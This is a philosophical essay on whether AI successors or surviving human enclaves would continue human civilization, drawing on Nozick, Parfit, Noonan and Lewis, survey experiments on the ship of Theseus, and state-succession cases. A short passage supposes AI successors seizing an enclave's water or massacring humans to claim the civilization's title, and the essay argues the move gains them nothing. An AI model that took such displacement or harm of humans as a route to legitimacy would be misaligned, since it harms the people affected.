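1. **Step by step.** Each stage only has to continue the one just before it, so the path leads into the enclave and stops when the enclave does.
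2. **Jumping.** The path leads into the enclave, but if it is short and comes to an end, we go back to the latest earlier stage that something still in existence continues closely enough. Human civilization resumes in the AI successors from the day the enclave dies.
3. **Going round.** This works like jumping, except that we also fill in the interval. The AI successors turn out to have been human civilization ever since the two societies parted.
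4. **Comparing with the original.** Whichever society is closer to the original at the time is human civilization, however often that changes.

| | Enclave dies out after ten years | Enclave dies out after a thousand years |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | Human civilization ends with the enclave | Human civilization ends with the enclave |
| Jumping | The enclave for ten years, then the AI successors | Human civilization ends with the enclave |
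| Going round | The AI successors from the start | Human civilization ends with the enclave |
| Comparing with the original | The enclave for ten years, then the AI successors | The enclave for a thousand years, then the AI successors if they are still close enough |

The right-hand column assumes that a thousand years is too long to be a short path, but that depends on what we compare it with. Noonan describes a version of Nozick's theory that favours whichever close enough continuer lasts longest. If the AI successors went on for a million years, a thousand-year human enclave could count as a short path, like the minute in which the old body lingered.

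Each way of tracing has a drawback. With the step-by-step method, human civilization would end if a small enclave survived for a few years and then died out, however much of it the AI successors carried on. Nozick thought it unfair for such a brief survival to have this lasting effect. Going round the overlap makes the present depend on the future. People in the enclave's fifth year could not know whether they were living in human civilization, because that would depend on whether their community still existed a century later. If each moment is compared with the original, the society that counts as human civilization could change repeatedly as one and then the other drifted further from the past.

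Jumping raises a question that Nozick asks about persons. If the man moves into the new body when the old one dies, who was in the new body before he arrived, and what happened to that person? Nozick considers whether the man has a gap in his existence, like the dismantled watch. If so, the person in the new body could commit a crime during the overlap and expect to go free, since nobody should punish the man for what happened when he did not exist. But Nozick thinks we may surely punish him.

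AI successors could try the same excuse. Suppose they seize the enclave's water during the ten years of overlap, and everyone there dies of thirst. They then claim to be human civilization, which they say had no part in the theft because it was in the enclave at the time. The excuse works no better for them than for Nozick's criminal, because the officials and machines that took the water are still in charge, whatever name they take.

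### Becoming human civilization by outliving it

On three of Nozick's four ways of tracing, the AI successors become human civilization, or turn out to have been it, if the enclave dies out soon enough. His conditions are the same whether the cause is a plague, a falling birth rate or a massacre, so the successors could apparently make themselves human civilization by killing the surviving humans.

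Noonan raises the same problem for persons. Suppose surgeons are about to put the two halves of a patient's brain into two bodies. On Nozick's theory she won't survive, because the two resulting people tie. If she bribes someone to destroy one half first, she will survive as the person who gets the other half. Nozick thought it would be unreasonable to pay much for this. He argued that in a tie, each person is as good a realization of her as there is, so she should care about each in the special way she cares about herself. Noonan objects that this changes the subject, since Nozick had set out to explain why people care specially about their own future, and on his theory neither of these people is her.

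Noonan's own explanation is simpler. The person who wakes up with the remaining half would have lived just as long if nobody had touched the other half. The bribe extends no one's life and leaves the world with one person fewer. Destroying an enclave would be equally pointless for the AI successors if they wanted to last, because it wouldn't lengthen their history or add anything to their libraries.

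Nozick came close to asking whether the manner of the rival's death matters. He imagined a machine that sends travellers to distant places by building their bodies there. One setting dissolves the body here, and a cheaper one leaves it intact. Thrifty travellers might choose the cheaper setting and arrange to die in some other way. He felt that an accidental death here might not be enough for the traveller to arrive there, but he left the question unresolved.

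How the humans disappear seems to matter for civilizations too. If the last humans had taught the machines everything they could and then chosen to have no children, many people would naturally say that the machines had inherited human civilization. Hardly anyone would say so if the machines had massacred the humans. But this difference may only reflect our opinion of the machines, because they could hold the same archives and run the same courts in both cases.

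A defender of Nozick can reply that a long overlap settles the matter permanently. Once the enclave has been human civilization for centuries, destroying it would destroy human civilization, and the killers would gain nothing. Shkrob mentions rules of recognition that can change over time but leave completed decisions in place, and calls them coherent without developing them. Such a rule would protect an old enclave's standing but not a new one's. If short overlaps don't count, a massacre in the tenth year would succeed where one in the nine-hundredth would fail, so anyone planning one would have a reason to act early. The step-by-step method protects new enclaves, since it settles the matter as soon as the two societies part, but it brings back the echo.

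Another reply is to accept the result but deny that it rewards anybody. A man who murders all his brothers and sisters becomes his parents' only living child, but this is no credit to him, and in many countries he can't legally inherit from his victims. Similarly, the AI successors might become the only remaining continuation of human civilization and deserve nothing for it. They would also be the civilization that had killed its own people. This reply makes the result much less troubling. It works best if "human civilization" is a title of the kind Noonan describes, because it isn't puzzling that a title can pass to a murderer.

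Critics can still say that the result refutes the theory. Their best argument applies even if the last humans die peacefully in their sleep. Nothing has happened to the AI successors, so it seems wrong that they should have become something five thousand years old overnight. This argument again relies on the only *x* and *y* principle, which has less force for civilizations than for persons, as the example of Latin suggests.

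Anyone who insists on the principle also has to give the AI successors the same status whether or not the humans survive. One option is to say that the successors are never human civilization, even if people died out long ago and the machines have faithfully kept up everything that machines can. A weight on descent above about 0.21 gives this result on the invented scores, as does a rule that no civilization without human beings is human civilization. The other option is to say that the successors are human civilization even while a thriving human enclave has at least as good a claim to that status.

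## Could both continue it, or neither?

If the AI successors and a human enclave are both human civilization, the three-line argument about the ships applies again. They can't both be the same thing as today's civilization unless they are the same thing as each other, and they aren't, because one could burn its libraries while the other kept them. The American philosopher David Lewis kept both claims without contradiction by giving up the assumption that there was only one thing before the division.

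### Two civilizations with one past

Lewis proposed multiple occupancy for persons in *Survival and Identity* (1976), and Noonan applies it to ships. If the rebuilt ship were the only one, it would be Theseus's old ship, taken apart and put back together, and its history would go back to the yard where it was first built. If a rival can't change a ship's history, the rebuilt ship's history still goes back to that yard when the repaired ship exists too. The same reasoning applies to the repaired ship. Since these are now two ships, two ships must have left the yard, made of the same planks in the same place, and sailed to Crete together.

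The same reasoning implies that two civilizations began in Sumer. They have shared their entire history since then, and they will separate when the AI successors and the displaced humans do.

The number of civilizations that exist today therefore depends on the future, so nobody alive today could count them. If civilization never divides, there is one now. If it divides once, there are already two, and if each branch later splits in two, there are already four.

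Noonan replies that in everyday counting, we often count things as one because they coincide for now. For example, people asked how many roads lead out of a village may say "one", even though two numbered routes share that road and separate a mile further on. Noonan borrows the phrase "as alike as one pea in a pod" to describe the two things before a division.

Lewis also thought that things have parts in time as well as in space, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. On this view the whole history would be shaped like a Y, and the stem together with each arm would make up one civilization. It isn't obvious why the stem alone shouldn't count as a civilization too. On the definition Noonan prefers, it does count if the two arms continue it equally well. An even division then involves three civilizations, one of which ends at the fork. "Our civilization", as people use the phrase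 today, would refer to the one that ends, though members of each branch could later say truthfully that their civilization had built the pyramids.

On Lewis's definition there are only two civilizations, and if they have an equal claim to the name "our civilization", it doesn't refer to either of them. A prediction about "our civilization" is then definitely true only if it holds for both. "Our civilization will have law courts in 2300" might be true, while "our civilization will bury its dead in 2300" would be neither true nor false, because only the human one would have dead to bury.

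Multiple occupancy is easier to accept for civilizations than for persons. It implies that, before a person divides, two people are thinking each of her thoughts. A civilization has no single mind, so this problem doesn't arise. It is also normal for two groups to have the same members, like Aristotle's tragic and comic choruses. But the choruses gave different performances, whereas the two civilizations would have done everything together for five thousand years.

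Multiple occupancy still requires each line to be continuous enough with earlier human civilization. On the invented scores, with the weights other than descent equal, the AI successors meet this requirement only if descent has a weight of about 0.21 or less. A human enclave also meets it at those weights, but humans living as dependents meet it only if the weight is at least 0.32. So on this view, both lines can continue the civilization only if the surviving humans are organised, as in the enclave.

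The encyclopedia also describes stage theory, an alternative that Katherine Hawley and others defend. On this theory, the things we talk about are momentary stages, and to say that something *will be* an enclave is to say that a suitably related later stage is one. Today's civilization will therefore be the enclave and will also be the AI successors. There is only one civilization today, as most people would expect, but "will be" no longer means numerical identity. Strictly speaking, today's civilization lasts only a moment, and Sumer was an earlier stage related to it.

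### One civilization in two parts

In *Personal Identity* (1971), Parfit considered another way of surviving as both: the two people produced by a division might together make up the original person, just as "the Pope's three crowns are one crown". He found this possible but awkward. If the two fought a duel, would three people be fighting? If one of them died, would that be both a murder and a suicide? He thought it simpler to say that there were two people and to find a new way of describing their relation to the original.

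This idea is much more natural for civilizations. Athens and Sparta fought each other for decades, but both belonged to Greek civilization. The displaced humans and the AI successors might similarly be two parts of one human civilization.

The invented scores show how much difference this could make. Suppose the whole receives the better of its two parts' scores on each dimension.

| Invented scores | Descent | Institutions | Culture | Self-direction | Closeness at equal weights |
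|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependents alone | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| AI successors alone | 0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.475 |
| Dependents and AI successors together | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.725 |
| Enclave and AI successors together | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.825 |

In the dependents case, neither the humans nor the AIs alone are close enough to earlier human civilization to continue it, but together they easily are. This fits the suspicion that the dependents never left the original civilization and still live in it, though they no longer run it.

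But adding together the scores of the human survivors and the AI successors doesn't make them one civilization. The two ships of Theseus together have all the old planks and an unbroken history, yet few people would call them a single ship. Something has to unite the parts, as a common language, gods and games united the Greek cities.

If humans survive as dependents of AI systems, the best test is probably again whether they still have standing. If they do, they belong to the society the AI systems run, much as children and pensioners belong to a society that other people run. If they don't, their ancestry doesn't count as that society's own just because it keeps them.

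An enclave of surviving humans and the AI successors could belong to one civilization, as Athens and Sparta did, if they shared a court, studied at each other's universities and argued about the same books. If the enclave only bought electricity from the AI successors and had no other contact with them, the two would be neighbouring but separate civilizations.

### A tie, or two poor matches

If the two branches don't form a whole, and there was only one civilization before they separated, the answer may be "neither". There were two ways to reach this answer with the invented scores. The enclave and the AI successors can tie, in which case either would be human civilization if the other didn't exist. Or the dependents and the AI successors can both be too distant from the original to qualify, even if only one of them were left.

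An exact tie between the surviving humans and the AI successors would be a coincidence, because their claims to continue the civilization differ in kind. The two halves of a divided amoeba always tie because they have the same kind of claim to be the original. The encyclopedia calls this symmetrical fission. It classes the ship of Theseus as asymmetrical, because one ship's claim rests on its planks and the other's on its gradual repair. "Neither" is a serious possibility mainly because a winner may need a clear margin, or because nobody knows precisely how much weight each kind of claim should get.

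The argument for "neither" is that any other choice would be arbitrary if the claims are equally good. The objection is that this treats an extra success as a failure. *Parfit on Division* describes a woman called Thelma, whose doctors replace her diseased body, including her brain, bit by bit with healthy duplicate parts. They keep the old parts in a freezer, where the disease gradually disappears, and then put them back together. There are now two Thelmas, and it "seems harsh" to say that neither is genuine. On this view, a civilization with two equally good heirs would likewise have ended because it had two instead of one, even though nobody had died and no book was lost.

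Some philosophers accept a stricter rule, on which identity ends whenever a history branches. *Parfit on Division* borrows an objection to this rule from Judith Jarvis Thomson. Nancy steps into a scanner, which builds a replica of her on Mars, and she steps out unharmed. The rule implies that Nancy no longer exists. By the same rule, robots could end human civilization by founding a good copy of it on Mars, even if nobody on Earth noticed. Nozick's theory avoids this because the Nancy who steps out is much closer to the original than her replica is.

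A tie might also interrupt human civilization only temporarily. Suppose that descent has a weight of 0.15 and the other weights are equal, and that an enclave gradually loses its courts, schools and independence until its people are dependents. The humans' closeness to today's civilization falls from 0.69 to 0.38, while that of the AI successors stays at 0.54. If the decline is steady and we compare both societies with today's civilization at each moment, the enclave is human civilization at first, neither society is for roughly the middle two-thirds of the decline, and the AI successors are after that. Nobody would see this gap begin, unlike the gap in the existence of Nozick's dismantled watch, whose parts lay visibly on the repairer's bench.

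### What a division can preserve

Parfit accepted that a person who divides is neither of the resulting people, but he denied that this is anything like death. She would survive if half her brain were transplanted and the other half destroyed, and her relation to the person who wakes up would be the same if the other half were not destroyed. "How could a double success be a failure?" he asked. He compared someone who dreads division to someone who thinks that a drug that will double his years of life would kill him. The only difference is that after a division the extra years run at the same time.

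Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is mostly the continuation of someone's memories, intentions and character, not identity. That continuation can be a matter of degree and can happen in two people, while identity is all or nothing and can hold between a person now and only one person later.

Sider (2000) notes in *Recent Work on Identity Over Time* that Parfit called the question of whether someone survives division "empty", meaning that the possible answers are different descriptions of the same facts. Parfit still thought the best answer was that she doesn't survive.

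Parfit illustrated this with nations and political parties as well as a club. "Was England the same nation after 1066?" he asked. Someone may know who died at Hastings, who got the land and which laws the Normans kept, and still have no answer. Nor do we have to decide whether the French Socialist Party, which split in 1881, ended then or continued as one of the two new parties. Most people accept that such questions can be empty when they are about parties and nations, but not when they are about themselves. Parfit most wanted to apply this claim to people, but it is less controversial for a civilization, which is more like a nation than a person.

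Sider describes a reply to Parfit by the philosopher Mark Johnston. Johnston thinks identity matters in all actual cases, and that division is an imaginary case to which our ordinary concepts of fear and concern don't apply. That may be right about people, who don't divide, but parties, churches and nations often do.

It is less clear that a civilization could preserve what matters in both branches. Noonan holds that, except for persons and perhaps some animals, we value things only for their features. He would not regret having his computer replaced with an equally good one. If civilizations were like computers, it would never have mattered whether a later one was the same as ours. But few people would swap their wedding ring for a perfect copy. They value that particular ring because of its history, and many people probably value their civilization partly in this way.

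Suppose a jeweller melts down a dead woman's gold ring and makes two rings for her daughters. Neither is the ring she wore, but each daughter has what she wanted, and they have no reason to argue about whose ring is really their mother's. Parfit thinks of division this way. But if the ring had a diamond, and one daughter took the stone while the other took the band, each would have something precious but only part of what mattered about the ring.

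The division between humans and AI successors would be more like this second case. Parfit's argument requires that neither branch lack anything except uniqueness, but here each lacks something the other has. The AI successors would have most of the institutions, and the humans would have the line of descent. Many people valued the combination of the two, such as a court in which people judged one another. Both dependents and AI successors would have lost this. An enclave would still have it on a smaller scale, so Parfit's consolation is much stronger there.

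### Nozick's Platonic glasses

Nozick agreed that a person has no reason to fear division as she would fear death, but he didn't conclude that identity is unimportant. He thought something can fall under a concept because nothing that exists fits it better. Noonan illustrates this with one of Nozick's examples, solidity. The physicist Arthur Eddington pointed out that a table is mostly empty space. If some objects had no gaps at all, only those would be solid, but since none do, a table is solid enough. Similarly, the best way for a person to continue is to have a single closest continuer, but in a tie, two equally close ones are good enough. This is why Nozick said she should care about both as she cares about herself.

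Nozick called this attitude looking through "Platonic glasses". Cooper quotes him as saying that someone who wears them sees the "glimmerings of something finer" in actual things. Nozick admitted that this overestimates what is there, but he thought that a person who refused to do it would be a prisoner of the world as it happens to be.

Parfit called this wishful thinking. Someone might be practically rational to see things as he would like them to be, if that satisfied him more, but he would still be theoretically irrational. Parfit compared this to wanting to plug into Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that gives people whatever experiences they like, though he considered it a milder case. Cooper defends Nozick using his later theory of belief, which says that a belief can be rational partly because of what it symbolises for the believer. The belief must also be credible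 enough, and Cooper thinks it is, since both branches are so similar to the original.

Noonan's more basic objection is that neither of them is the original person. If so, neither can be the best example of being her.

Even if the glasses work for persons, someone has to wear them. Cooper says that human beings have a motive to do so, because they would otherwise have to regard division as the end of them, but that ships have no such motive. A civilization doesn't have one either. Its members might, but most people alive today wouldn't expect to live through the division. The people with the strongest motive may be those who build AI systems and would like to think that nothing will be lost. Cooper's defence would count the importance of this belief to them as extra support for it. That is a worse reason to accept the belief here than in a patient's case, because the builders' belief is also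 about what happens to everyone else.

The glasses are most useful in the enclave case, if the branches tie and each is close enough to be human civilization by itself. They don't help at equal weights in the dependents case, because both branches are below the threshold, and a branch below it doesn't qualify even if nothing else comes closer.

That threshold is hard to defend as a guide to what we should care about. According to Noonan, Nozick held that people care equally about their closest continuer whether it is very close or only just close enough. Parfit objected, and Noonan agrees with him. AI successors with no human rivals and a closeness of 0.51 would be human civilization, but if they gave up a few old customs and fell to 0.49, they wouldn't be. It would be strange to care a great deal about the first society and much less about the second.

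### Partly the same, or no answer

Hobbes's description of the half-repaired ship as "partly the same" makes more sense as a claim about shared parts than as a compromise about numerical identity. Sharing parts isn't transitive. The half-repaired ship shares some planks with the ship that sailed to Crete and others with the fully repaired one, but those two share none with each other. We can therefore say that the displaced humans and the AI successors are both partly the same as today's civilization without running into the problem that the three-line argument describes.

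This is true in both the dependents case and the enclave case, though the enclave preserves more of the old civilization. But little has to survive for something to be partly the same. If a museum saved three of Theseus's planks, its collection would be partly the same as his ship. Hobbes's phrase is useful for reporting what went where, but not for deciding whether either branch has preserved enough to be human civilization.

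Our concepts may give no answer to that. The encyclopedia's example is a club that gradually changes its rules, members and location until it may be neither true nor false that it is the original club. This could be because nobody has made the club's name precise enough, or because the club itself has no definite identity. Gareth Evans and Nathan Salmon argued against the second explanation. Their argument, applied to civilizations, goes like this:

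1. Suppose it is indeterminate whether the AI society is human civilization.
2. It is determinate that human civilization is human civilization.
3. So human civilization has a property that the AI society lacks, namely being determinately human civilization.
4. By Leibniz's Law, the AI society is not human civilization.

If this is right, an identity assumed to be indeterminate doesn't hold at all. Some philosophers reply that step 4 shows only that the two aren't determinately identical, which step 1 already implied. But if the argument works, any indeterminacy must come from the name, which is easy to believe when the name is as vague as "human civilization".

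We can then treat each reasonable set of weights as one way of making the name precise. A verdict is settled if it holds under all of them. In the dependents case, the tests from the foragers and the occupied country left all three verdicts open, so none is settled. In the enclave case, they ruled out a clear lead for the AI successors. So on the invented scores, it is settled that the AI successors are not human civilization while the enclave exists. But under some of these weights the enclave has no clear lead either, so it isn't settled whether the enclave is human civilization or neither is.

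*Parfit on Division* objects that Parfit never argued against leaving such questions open. He showed that it would be arbitrary to choose one of the two resulting people, but it doesn't follow that the original person is neither. It may be indeterminate which one she is, or whether she is either. The paper recommends leaving the question open until someone gives a good reason to settle it. That seems right for the dependents case, where people could agree about every court, song and family and still have no grounds for preferring one reasonable set of weights to another.

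## How do people judge cases with two claimants?

Researchers have put versions of Hobbes's puzzle to thousands of people, most of whom had never studied philosophy. *The Ship of Theseus Puzzle* (Rose, Machery and colleagues, 2020) used a story about a rowboat called Drifter, which a man named John built thirty years ago. John has since replaced every plank but kept the old ones in his shed, and last month he reassembled them according to his original plans. He has promised to lend Drifter to two friends, who disagree about which boat that is. Participants had to side with either the friend who chose the repaired boat or the one who chose the boat made of the old planks.

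The researchers collected answers in 22 locations and analysed those of the 2,426 people who had understood which boat contained the old planks. Overall, 64% chose the repaired boat. In Italy 82% did, while in Mongolia people split evenly. Among the Nasa, an Indigenous people of Colombia, 71% chose the old planks, though only 56 Nasa took part. People on both sides were confident, at about 79 out of 100. More reflective people were more divided. On a short test of whether people check their first intuition, 76% of those with the lowest score chose the repaired boat, compared with 58% of those with the highest.

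Rose and colleagues conclude that people use two criteria, form and matter, and weight them differently. They also think the results show that the story is a genuine puzzle, because people feel pulled both ways. In *How to Test the Ship of Theseus* (2020), Campdelacreu, García-Moya and colleagues object that disagreement between people is not conflict within a person. Readers disagree about who writes novels under the name Elena Ferrante, for example, but nobody thinks this makes identity paradoxical. Participants who felt pulled both ways by the rowboat story had no way to say so, and Campdelacreu and colleagues recommend adding the answers "both", "neither" and "I do not know". They also recommend telling the story in three steps, first with an object whose parts are gradually replaced, then with one that is taken apart and reassembled, and then with both together.

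### When people can answer "both"

Five later online studies, each with roughly a hundred British and American participants, added "both" and "neither" as possible answers. In every study, "both" was the most common answer (44% to 71%) and "neither" was the least common (3% to 7%). In one study, though, the lead of "both" over the repaired boat, 44% to 34%, could have been due to chance.

The same participants then had to pick the better candidate.

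| Story | Repaired vessel | Rebuilt vessel |
|---|---|---|
| Rowboat, borrowed for an outing | 66% | 34% |
| Rowboat, borrowed for a museum exhibition | 50% | 50% |
| Rowboat, borrowed for an outing, with the earlier question reworded | 67% | 33% |
| Ship, in a shorter story | 32% | 68% |
| Ship, in the shorter story, with the earlier question reworded | 43% | 57% |

The samples are small, but the majority for the repaired boat disappeared when the friends wanted to exhibit Drifter instead of rowing it. So the 64% in the larger study may be partly due to John's friends wanting to go out on the water.

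Most people who answered "both" probably meant that each boat continued the original in a different respect, not that the two boats were numerically identical. In the first two studies, they agreed only that there was "a sense in which" each friend was right. In their written explanations, people said that one boat had the original wood while the other had the original's history, and nobody suggested that a single boat was in two places. These explanations are closer to Hobbes's "partly the same" than to the philosophical defences of "both".

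In other experiments, people tended to favour the object with the old parts. Marchak and Hall (2022), in *Children's Understanding of Proper Names and Descriptions*, tested adults and five- and six-year-olds on a simplified version of the puzzle, in which a truck becomes two objects. De Freitas and Rips (2024), in *Is Personal Identity Intransitive?*, report that most of those participants chose the object with the old parts over "both". In an earlier experiment, De Freitas and Rips asked 52 adults about each ship separately. On a scale of 1 to 6, agreement that the ship was the original averaged 4.54 for the ship with the old planks and 3.81 for the ship with the new ones, and 42% of people accepted both.

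That experiment also suggested that some people take "Theseus's ship" to mean any ship that belongs to Theseus, which could describe two ships at once. "Human civilization" is ambiguous in the same way. Someone might call both an enclave and the AI successors "human civilization" and mean only that both are civilizations of a broadly human kind.

### Nozick's theory as an experiment

Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, tested how people weight the dimensions of closeness. They asked 1,525 Americans to imagine that an accident during space travel would split them into two people, A and B. One would get the traveller's body and the other a random stranger's. The researchers divided personality, memory, friends and possessions in the same way, which gave 32 possible combinations, and each participant saw one.

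In the first of two studies, participants divided $100,000 in compensation between A and B. In the second, they had to leave an indivisible inheritance to one of them. Giving B the traveller's memories multiplied the odds that people would choose B by about 9.5. Personality multiplied the odds by 3.7, the body by 1.6 and friends by 1.4, while possessions had no clear effect. The average participant's choices imply the sort of rough exchange rate between dimensions that Morreau doubted. They don't show that the rate is correct, and individuals differed in how much they cared about the body and friends.

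When memory and personality went to different people, more than half of the participants in the first study divided the money roughly equally. Some may just have wanted to be fair, but AI successors and displaced humans would present a similar split between claimants. Some participants strongly agreed that the traveller would now be two people, though more disagreed, and others thought the traveller would no longer exist.

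De Freitas and Rips tested Nozick's view that the presence of a rival matters. They asked 350 people to imagine that scientists had made a perfect copy of them. When the original was still alive and the story did not describe the copy's point of view, 87% said they were the original and 13% said they were both. Across all versions of the story, 15% identified with the copy alone if the original lived, and 24% did if the scientists killed the original.

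In another experiment, 176 people read that the original was dead and that the copy felt as if it had just switched bodies, and 32% identified with the copy. When scientists in the story then revived the original, the figure fell to 16%, although nothing about the copy had changed. The only *x* and *y* principle forbids this dependence on a rival. However, most people did not follow Nozick's theory exactly. Of the 56 who had first identified with the copy, 13 switched to the original, 23 switched to "both", 19 stayed with the copy and one chose "neither".

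People were much more likely to answer "both" when neither claimant had an advantage. In a story about a man called Derek, a machine scans him at home and rebuilds him in two other houses, leaving his own house empty. When asked who was Derek, 62% of people said both men were. When De Freitas and Rips asked a second group which of the men could get into bed with Derek's wife, 57%, still a majority, said both. The researchers take the decrease as a sign that people don't fully mean what they say about identity, but a five-point difference is weak evidence for that.

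Their last experiment asked people to imagine being in both houses at once, and only 26% reported experiencing two consciousnesses. The others imagined a single viewpoint, such as one that switched between the houses. This may explain why we find it harder to accept "both" as an answer about ourselves than about a civilization.

### Nations, bands and universities

The experiments on groups have tested a simpler case, with only one claimant. *Normative judgments and individual essence* (De Freitas, Tobia and colleagues, 2015) described a small country called Bellshore. In most of its regions, the government teaches people to speak their minds in public, while in the rest it teaches them to discriminate against anyone who is different. Some regions then change their policies, so that most of the country's regions teach discrimination. Other participants read the story in reverse, with the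 country improving. Similar stories described a band, a university, a conference and a physics paper.

The 234 participants rated how strongly they agreed that the thing was no longer the same, on a scale of 1 to 7. The average was 5.67 after a decline and 4.99 after an improvement. Both averages are above the midpoint of 4, so participants tended to agree even when the thing had improved, though less strongly than when it had declined.

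Whether people see a change as a decline depends on their values. In a second study, conservatives were more likely than liberals to say that a scouting club or a conference had lost its identity when it moved in a liberal direction, and liberals were more likely to say so when it moved in a conservative direction. The correlations were modest, at about 0.25. Still, people who welcome AI successors and people who dread them may disagree about whether human civilization has continued even if they agree on all the facts.

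People may care less about whether a thing is good than about whether it still does what it is for. In Rose (2015), *Persistence through function preservation*, participants read versions of the Drifter story in which one of the two boats still worked perfectly. They rated which boat was the original on a scale from 1 (the repaired boat) to 7 (the rebuilt one). The average was 2.79 when the repaired boat worked, 5.03 when the rebuilt one did, and 3.75 when the story did not mention how well either worked. People even judged a rock this way. If touching it had relieved John's eczema, they tended to identify the original with whichever of two later rocks still relieved it.

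Rose, Schaffer and Tobia, in *Folk Teleology Drives Persistence Judgments*, then compared the two explanations. In one story, an institute in Nazi Germany taught both ordinary academic subjects and Nazi ideology. A new rector either kept one kind of course and dropped the other, or ended all teaching and turned the institute into something else, such as a weapons laboratory or an organization that helped Jews. On a scale where 7 meant the old institute still existed, the average was 4.24 if it went on teaching and 2.75 if it stopped. Moral change made less difference, with averages of 3.83 for improvement and 3.15 for decline. The researchers also used stories about a band, a physics paper and a gardening tool. In statistical models of all four cases, only people's views about purpose directly affected their judgements of identity.

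If people judge civilizations in the same way, their view of the AI successors will depend on what they think civilization is for. Someone who thinks it exists so that humans can live well might accept that AI systems that looked after dependents would continue it, but deny that an AI economy that kept every old procedure and ignored humans would. Someone who thinks it exists to increase knowledge might accept both as continuations.

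### How much should these answers count?

Surveys can show how people use a concept and which features matter most to them. If "human civilization" works like a title, as Noonan's account suggests, usage helps determine which society holds it, so survey answers matter a great deal. But majority opinion cannot make two different societies numerically identical. Woike and colleagues likewise say that no experimental result could refute Nozick's theory as an account of how we ought to judge.

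Rose goes further and thinks philosophers should ignore ordinary judgements about whether objects persist, because those judgements rest on a superstitious belief that everything in nature has a purpose. Two of the later paper's three authors agree. The argument is strong for rocks but much weaker for courts, schools and pension funds, which people did create for a purpose.

The phrase "not the same" is also ambiguous. *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts* discusses Phineas Gage, a railway foreman whose character reportedly changed after an iron rod went through his head in 1848. People may say the man after the accident is not Gage, though in another sense he obviously is. The paper compares this with concepts that have two sets of criteria. For example, a woman who works in a laboratory but fakes her data is a scientist by profession, yet we might say she is no scientist at all.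 Similarly, people who say Bellshore is no longer the same country may mean that it has betrayed its ideals, not that another country has taken its place.

### An experiment that is still missing

No published study appears to have tested how people judge between AI successors and displaced humans, or even between two claimants to a nation's identity. A study could use a story about a country called Maren, whose citizens gradually and lawfully hand over every public office, business and newspaper to AI systems. The systems keep the old laws and archives. A century later, the descendants of the former citizens live on an island off the coast, where their families have always kept up a parliament, courts and schools.

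Besides this enclave case, the experiment would include a second version in which the descendants live comfortably in flats all over Maren but govern nothing, and a third in which the last of them has died peacefully. Each would need a matching version in which human immigrants take over the offices instead of AI systems. With about 100 people for each of the six versions, the experiment would need about 600 participants.

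They would answer three questions, always with the option of saying that there is no definite answer:

1. Is the society that now runs the old offices the same country as the original Maren?
2. Are the descendants, taken together, the same country as the original Maren?
3. Are these two societies one and the same country?

In the third version, participants would answer only the first question. Anyone who answered yes, yes and no would face the three-line argument about the ships, and the researchers could then ask what they meant by "the same". At the end, participants would say whether the change was good, since their values might have influenced their other answers.

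Nozick's theory predicts that more people will accept the AI systems as Maren when the descendants have died out than when they have an island parliament. The "only *x* and *y*" principle predicts no difference. The twin versions would separate two possible reasons for rejecting the AI systems. If people rejected the immigrants as often as the AI systems, descent from the original citizens would probably matter to them. If they accepted the immigrants, they would probably care more about whether those in charge were human.

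## How have states settled rival claims to continuity?

When a country breaks up, other governments soon have to decide whose ambassador to receive, who owes the old debts and who takes the country's seat at the United Nations (UN). So they have had to rule on real cases in which rivals claimed to continue the same country.

International lawyers distinguish continuing states from successor states. A continuing state is the same legal person as before, even if it has lost land and people, so it keeps its treaties and memberships. A successor state is a new legal person. It may take over some of the old state's rights and duties, but it normally has to apply to join organisations such as the UN. When Bangladesh broke away from Pakistan in 1971, Pakistan continued and kept its UN seat, though it had lost more than half its people. Bangladesh joined later as a new member.

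In law, a change of government, even by revolution, doesn't normally end a state. Lawyers treat France as one state through its kings, emperors and republics, whereas Aristotle would have counted a new state whenever the constitution changed. The law is closer here to Hobbes, who thought a city could stay the same while its people changed.

### Russia and the Soviet seat

In December 1991 the leaders of Russia, Ukraine and Belarus signed an agreement whose preamble declared that the Soviet Union was "ceasing its existence as a subject of international law". On 16 December the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, announced that Russia would "continue" to hold the Soviet seat at the UN, which came with permanent membership of the Security Council and a veto. The American Bar Association's *How did the Soviet Union's permanent seat end up in the hands of the Russian Federation?* points out that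 Russia contradicted itself by agreeing that the Soviet Union was finished and then claiming its seat.

Russia had about three quarters of the Soviet Union's land and economy and just over half its people. The other claimants also agreed to its claim. On 21 December 1991, the leaders of eleven former Soviet republics, including Ukraine, backed Russia taking the Soviet Union's seat at the United Nations.

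The UN never voted on whether Russia could take the Soviet Union's seat. The Secretary-General circulated Yeltsin's letter and left the decision to the member states, according to Opinio Juris' *No, Russia Can (Still) Not be Removed From the UN Security Council* (2023). Nobody objected, so Russia took the seat. The legal scholar Yehuda Blum complained in 1993 that there had been sounder ways to do it.

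Ukraine has since changed its position. In 2022 its ambassador told the Security Council that Russia's membership was illegitimate because the General Assembly had never voted to admit it. Opinio Juris' *Removing Russia from the Security Council* (2022) goes further and argues that a Ukrainian representative should fill the Soviet seat, since Ukraine was both a Soviet republic and a founding member of the UN. But Ukraine's founding membership also helps to explain why it backed Russia's claim in 1991, since it already had its own UN seat and lost little by letting Russia take the Soviet one.

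### Yugoslavia and Czechoslovakia

By April 1992 four of Yugoslavia's six republics had declared independence. The remaining two, Serbia and Montenegro, formed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia, with its capital in Belgrade, and claimed to be the same state as before. Djokic (1992), in *Letter dated 6 May 1992 from the Charge d'affaires*, sent Belgrade's case to the UN on behalf of the Yugoslav mission there. It rested on several kinds of continuity:

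- The citizens of both republics wanted to stay in Yugoslavia.
- The old federal parliament had itself adopted the new constitution, by which the old state was "transformed" into the new one.
- Yugoslavia's embassies would stay open without interruption.
- The government would honour every treaty, and it counted itself a founding member of the UN.

Belgrade also offered to divide the old state's assets and debts, and to let the other republics join international organisations as separate states.

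The UN Security Council's *Resolution 777* (1992) stated that the old Yugoslavia "has ceased to exist" and that Belgrade could not automatically continue its membership. Three days later the General Assembly agreed, by 127 votes to 6 with 26 abstentions, that Belgrade should apply for membership and meanwhile take no part in the Assembly's work. Its resolution, *Recommendation of the Security Council of 19 September 1992* (1992), left out the clause about the old state having ceased to exist.

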